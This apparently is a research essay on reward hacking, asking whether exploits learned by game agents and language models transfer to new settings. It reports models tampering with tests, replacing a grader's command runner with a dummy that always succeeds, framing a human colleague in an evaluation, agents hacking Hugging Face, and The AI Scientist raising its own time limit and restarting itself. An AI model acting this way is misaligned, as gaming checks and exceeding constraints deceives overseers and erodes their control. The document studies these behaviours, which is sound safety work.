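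The study suggests that learning to exploit one kind of task can change a model's behaviour in unrelated situations, which is different from the exploits themselves transferring. The evaluations gave the models opportunities for misconduct, but they weren't programming tasks with the old flaw, so they don't show whether the exploits would have kept earning reward elsewhere.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with openly available models. As controls, they ran the same reinforcement learning with the exploits disabled. Most models that learned to cheat after reading about the exploits in their prompts also misbehaved more than the controls in two of the evaluations, but the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, changed very little.

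Results varied widely between models. In one evaluation, a model assisting a trading firm can frame a human colleague for breaking the rules, which would lead the firm to expand its use of AI. After learning about the exploits from documents and then learning to use them, two runs of Olmo-7B framed the colleague in 65% and 39% of trials, and two runs of Olmo-32B did so in 25% and 15%. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat but showed less misconduct overall than its comparison models.

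For Olmo-7B, the control with the exploits disabled also drifted slightly towards misconduct, which made it less clear how much of the increase was due to the exploits. The invented documents alone made two of the four models behave worse, before any reinforcement learning. Comparing only the original and final models would have made all of these changes look like effects of the exploits.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a more consistent effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and described the available exploits in the prompt. As a control, they trained it in a version of the environment without the exploits. Misconduct increased only in the runs that learned to cheat. Among those runs, the increase largely disappeared if the training prompt had described cheating as acceptable.

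They also tried to convey the same message before training, through about 56,000 invented documents that presented exploits as a way to help developers find flaws. The model then spoke well of exploits when asked, but it behaved worse after learning to use them. Its misconduct scores in four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. There are 126 ways to choose four runs out of nine, so if the documents made no difference, the chance that those four would have the four highest scores is

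1/126 ≈ 0.008

The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs, although all nine runs used the same model and the same small set of problems.

Other models learned to cheat without this wider change. Yudelson and Ivanov gave their models the six evaluations from the Anthropic study. The models almost never misbehaved, except on one evaluation where Kimi K2.5 had sometimes misbehaved even before training. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke a wider change by telling the models during training that cheating was evil and forbidden. Cheating dropped briefly and then returned, and the models' behaviour on the evaluations barely changed. The researchers had not given their models documents about exploits, and they suggest such documents may lead a model to treat cheating as part of a malicious character.

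Outside controlled experiments, it is even harder to connect exploits to wider misconduct. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days, as described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The incident does not show which training produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

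## How much can the game record tell us about language models?

The game record shows that training readily produces exploits, but it is a poor guide to how much a language model's exploits will transfer to new settings. Most of the game agents transferred almost no skills, so their exploits were unlikely to transfer either. Language models also differ from those agents in ways that weaken the main reasons for expecting exploits to stay in the environment where they were learned. How much this matters depends on which lesson one draws from the games, and at least three are defensible.

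### Local habits that developers can patch

An optimist can argue that exploits are tied to the situations in which they were learned, because training strengthens particular actions in particular states. A trained policy would then contain the specific exploits the algorithm found, but no general inclination to cheat. Developers could remove most of the problem by watching for exploits during training and repairing the flaws behind them, and any exploit they missed would do little harm elsewhere.

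Many repairs have been simple. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that played Pokémon Red and was rewarded for each screen unlike those it had already seen. It left the first room quickly, then stayed in one part of the starting town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new images. Its designer, Whidden, raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. In another case, people judged from a video whether a robot hand was holding an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth.

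A fix can also be exploited. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which Wilke and colleagues studied self-copying computer programs that evolved by mutation. To block every mutation that sped up copying, the researchers tested each mutant in isolation and discarded it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates eventually rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs. This required no understanding of tests or deception. The filter had become part of the environment to which the programs adapted, much as KataGo's defences did for the later Go adversaries.

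### Turner's essay and its critics

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained agents will not generally pursue reward for its own sake, a claim that serves as a premise for the local-habits view. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. The boat in the invented race needn't be one. When the targets stop returning, the boat, with its policy frozen, keeps circling, whereas a capable reward optimizer would look for points elsewhere.

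An agent with no interest in reward can still have a habit, such as overwriting test files, that works in hundreds of tasks, so exploits need not stay local and patching may not be enough. Turner's essay is about what a trained agent pursues, not how widely an unintended solution works, so we shouldn't count him as a supporter of the patching argument.

In a note added in September 2023, Turner limits the essay's claim to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO. A model-free agent doesn't predict the results of its actions before choosing one. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online question prompted by the essay, reports that a writer known as gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. It asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter.

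Part of the dispute comes from the word "target". Every reinforcement learning algorithm pushes a policy towards more reward, but the trained policy may or may not look for reward when it acts. An agent that plans does look for it. Suppose a boat has fixed weights but can simulate possible routes and take the one with the highest predicted score. On the invented track with the buoy, the frozen looping policy earned 3. With an accurate model of that track and its scoring, the planning boat would find the buoy and earn 20 in its first race. If it still used a model of the old track, it would keep circling and earn 3 as well.

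Most of the famous game exploits came from agents that didn't plan in this way. Language models often learn through policy-gradient methods too, but they can write out several options and compare them before acting, so it is unclear whether they fall within Turner's restriction.

### The wrong kind of agent, or the same search with more knowledge?

A sceptic can argue that game agents are the wrong evidence about language models. Most were small networks trained from scratch on one task, while language models start reinforcement learning with broad knowledge of code, people and exams. If so, neither the game exploits nor their failure to transfer should change how worried we are about language models. Dharna and colleagues accept the main premise, writing that agents trained from scratch usually struggle to generalise beyond a single narrow task, and that agents built on broadly pretrained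 models do much better.

Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation is at work in classic reinforcement learning agents and pretrained models, and that broad knowledge makes it more effective at finding exploits. Pretrained models, they write, "supercharge" the old failures. They therefore reject the hope that a model that has absorbed human common sense would understand what a task is for and stop exploiting it. They also advise researchers to keep distrusting a new reward function even after extensive testing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that patching is largely enough.

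One of their cases shows how broad knowledge can make more exploits possible. Pourcel and colleagues built a system to collect programming puzzles for every combination of skills, in which one language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills each one required. In a version that started with only three puzzles, the first model began describing simple scripts in comments as needing advanced skills, and the second model copied these descriptions into its labels. A network trained from scratch on Atari screens could hardly have found this exploit, because it depends on writing plausible statements about code.

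But "supercharge" suggests that exploits become more frequent or more harmful, and an anecdote can't establish that without a comparison on the same task. The NetHack experiments come closest to such a comparison, because the hallucination trick appeared only in agents rewarded according to a language model's preferences. Yet such agents looked for the real Oracle when the language model was given reworded instructions. The language model's knowledge therefore made both the exploit and playing as intended easier to reach.

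### Where language models depart from the game agents

The argument that exploits stay local rests on four premises about game agents. Each of them is weaker for language models.

| Premise for game agents | What differs for language models |
|---|---|
| The agent has no concept of a loophole | The text used in pretraining includes descriptions of cheating |
| Training in one environment leaves behaviour in others to chance | Tasks share a language, so training on one also changes responses to others |
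| A flaw in one environment is usually missing from the next | Many tasks use similar tools and graders |
| The learning algorithm finds exploits and the trained policy repeats them | A model with fixed weights can inspect a task and try several approaches |

A language model is trained on text that describes rigged tests and copied answers before it gets its first reward. Rewards could therefore strengthen an idea that already applies to many tasks, rather than a movement that works in one part of one game. Dharna and colleagues give examples from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs to solve mathematical problems and a second program scores them. The language model guessed the names of functions in software libraries, and FunSearch once found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to something easier to match. Random changes to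 program code would be very unlikely to do this.

The experiments with invented documents about exploits also suggest that what a model has read can affect what it does after learning to cheat. But reading about cheating isn't enough to make a model learn it, since all eight models in the Countdown experiment had presumably read about cheating and only two learned to do it through reinforcement learning alone. For a cleaner test, researchers could pretrain two models on the same text, but with the passages about cheating removed for one of them, and then give both the same reinforcement learning.

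### How a shared cue can spread an exploit

A small calculation shows why a common language matters. Suppose a model's tendency to cheat is

z = −3 + (weight of a cue that all tasks share) + (weight peculiar to the task)

and the probability of cheating is 1/(1 + e^−z), as in the earlier two-input policy. The shared cue might be a visible test. Both weights start at zero, so the model cheats about 5% of the time. Training rewards cheating until z reaches 3 and the model cheats on 95% of its training tasks. The two weights must then add up to 6.

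With one training task, the shared weight and the task's own weight are both active every time, so each rises to 3. With n equally common tasks, the shared weight is still active every time, but each task's own weight is active only one time in n, so the shared weight rises to 6n/(n + 1). A new task has the shared cue, but its own weight is untrained.

| Number of training tasks | Shared weight after training | Cheating on a new task with the same cue |
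|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 73% |
| 10 | 5.45 | 92% |

Without a shared cue, cheating on the new task would stay at 5% no matter how many tasks the model trained on. In this example, training on many tasks helps an exploit spread because the tasks share little besides the cue.

Real models don't divide the credit so evenly. In one Countdown experiment, every training prompt included a passage about the loophole. If we add this passage to the one-task example as a third weight, each weight reaches 2, and cheating should still be at 73% after the passage is removed. In the experiment, removing it almost stopped the cheating. So language can tie an exploit to a single passage as well as spread it to other tasks.

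### Shared graders and searching during a task

The CoastRunners exploit depended on a lagoon in one course, but hundreds of programming tasks may use the same test software. One of the trained models described earlier replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success. This trick could work on any task whose grader relies on that program.

Dharna and colleagues describe an even broader exploit of a shared grader. A team at OpenAI accidentally trained a language model too hard against a network that rated how positive a text was. The model learned to steer its stories towards a wedding party from every prompt in the reported tests, although all of those prompts came from fiction. The same network rated every story, so the trick earned a high score whatever the prompt. Nobody appears to have tested whether the model would have kept writing about weddings under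 a grader that gave them low scores.

When tasks share a grader, repairs can spread too. Pourcel and colleagues stopped showing the puzzle writer's comments to the labelling model, which closed that loophole for every puzzle at once. In Rainbow Teaming, a program searching for prompts that would make a chatbot give unsafe answers also found prompts that led the grader to classify safe answers as unsafe. Samvelyan and colleagues switched to a judge that compared answers instead of scoring them one at a time, and it was harder to fool. In this respect, patching may work better for language models than it did for games, provided somebody notices the exploit.

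Hide-and-seek players needed hundreds of millions of games to discover box surfing, but a language model agent can read the files, run a command, see an error and try something else within one task. The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that uses language models to run machine learning experiments, had two hours for each run. When one experiment ran out of time, the system raised the limit in its own code to four hours instead of speeding up the experiment. In another run, it edited a script to restart itself, and the script kept doing so until it crashed.

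Dharna and colleagues mention no training on these experiments, so the system apparently found both changes while working on the task. They also mention no reward for extending the limit, so this is a case of getting around a constraint rather than a learned exploit that transferred. The controlled evidence is mixed, since Yudelson and Ivanov's trained models could search for flaws with fixed weights but didn't do so reliably.

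### A Minecraft agent in between

Bowen Baker, who led the hide-and-seek study, later worked on agents that fall between a game network trained from scratch and a language model. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a network to imitate about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to obtain a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, rewarding it for each item needed along the way.

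Without pretraining, the agent got almost no reward. Collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, and an agent that attacked at random half the time would manage this about once in 2⁶⁰ (roughly 10¹⁸) attempts. The agent that started from the broad pretrained model reached a reward of about 13. An agent that started from a version of that model with extra training on early play reached 25 and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games.

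According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent that started from the broad model learned the inventory glitch described earlier, and the one with extra training on early play didn't. They suspected that the first agent failed mainly because a phantom crafting table can't produce a wooden pickaxe.

The original paper gives a different account. Baker and colleagues report that the agent based on the broad model learned everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces, but failed to smelt the iron, probably because the pretrained model was so unlikely to smelt unprompted. Mining iron ore requires a real pickaxe, so the agent in the published results can't have been stuck with a phantom crafting table. Neither the paper's section on reinforcement learning nor the matching appendix mentions the glitch.

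Both accounts could be right if they describe different training runs, since Baker and colleagues also ran preliminary experiments with other settings. Jeff Clune co-wrote both papers, so a simple misunderstanding is less likely. But Dharna and colleagues give no figures for how often the agent used the glitch, and the main results in the 2022 paper come from one training run per condition.

The two starting models also differed less than the later account suggests. Dharna and colleagues describe the early-game model as pretrained only on the first minutes of human play. According to the 2022 paper, however, it was the broad model with further training on a subset of the same videos. Both models had therefore been trained on the same broad set of videos, and the early-game model had extra training on the opening.

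Extra practice could explain why only one of them fell for the glitch. Suppose a phantom crafting table always earns 1. An attempt to make a real table succeeds with probability p, and then earns 1 plus V, the expected reward from later items. The honest attempt is better on average if

p(1 + V) > 1

If the agent can hardly use the table and V is 0.5, p must be above 67%, but if V is 9, p only has to be above 10%. The items from a wooden pickaxe to an iron pickaxe were worth up to 20 points in total, so V could grow greatly as the agent improved. In tests before reinforcement learning, the extra training on early play multiplied the number of crafting tables by 2.5 and the number of planks by 6.1, although Baker and colleagues measured this on a larger network than the one they used for reinforcement learning.

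If the story of the glitch is accurate, pretraining helped the agent reach the exploit, and more practice at the intended task helped it avoid the exploit. This fits the view that the same optimisation occurs with or without broad knowledge, but not a simple rule that more knowledge leads to more exploitation.

### Can failed transfer in games reassure us?

Even if language models resembled game agents more closely, the games would offer few direct tests. Suppose researchers froze three agents with unrelated exploits and all three exploits failed in a new environment. If exploits in general carried over 63% of the time, this would still happen with a probability of

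0.37³ ≈ 0.05

Three failures to transfer would therefore be weak evidence that exploits usually work only in the setting where they were learned. The record has few clean tests of frozen policies, and some of those showed partial transfer. The Q\*bert bug sometimes worked from new starts, and the Go adversary sometimes beat programs it had not trained against.

The published cases aren't a random sample either. Dharna and colleagues chose 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers because the behaviour was surprising. Researchers recounted 16 first-hand for the collection, and the rest came from interviews, papers and other public accounts. The collection mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a model will misbehave. It is good evidence that many kinds of system produce exploits, but it can't show how often, because it doesn't count the training runs in which nothing odd happened.

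Selection could also distort the apparent rate of transfer. A boat that burns while driving in circles is easy to notice, but an exploit that keeps earning reward in new environments may be mistaken for skill. Suppose half of 100 exploits transfer, and researchers notice and publish 10 of the 50 that don't transfer but only 2 of the 50 that do. Readers would then see transfer in 2 of 12 published cases, or 17%, when the true rate is 50%. The bias could run the other way if exploits that transfer make better stories.

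People may also stop calling an unintended method an exploit once it works outside a game. In a nuclear fusion project, a reinforcement learning controller stabilized the plasma in a real reactor by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose. The physicists asked the team not to use the coils that way again because it strained the machine. Dharna and colleagues count this case as one of AI's contributions to science rather than as an exploit.

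The weak general skills of game agents are a more serious problem for the inference. When a PPO agent can no longer box because its boxer has turned red, the failure of an exploit in the same agent would say very little about exploits. A fairer measure would compare the two:

relative transfer = (share of exploit reward kept) / (share of ordinary skill kept)

An agent that keeps 10% of its skill and 10% of its exploit reward has a relative transfer of 1, so its exploit is no more local than its other skills. An agent that keeps 90% of its skill and 10% of its exploit reward has a relative transfer of 0.11, which would be good evidence of a local exploit. If an agent keeps neither, the result is 0/0 and the test is uninformative.

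Many frozen Atari agents lost nearly all their skill on altered games, but those tests mostly measured ordinary play. If relative transfer were generally near 1, a language model that kept 90% of its programming skill on new tasks would also keep about 90% of its gains from exploits, provided the new tasks had the same flaws. Researchers could measure relative transfer by training one copy of a model on sound programming tasks and another on exploitable ones, then testing both on new tasks of each kind.
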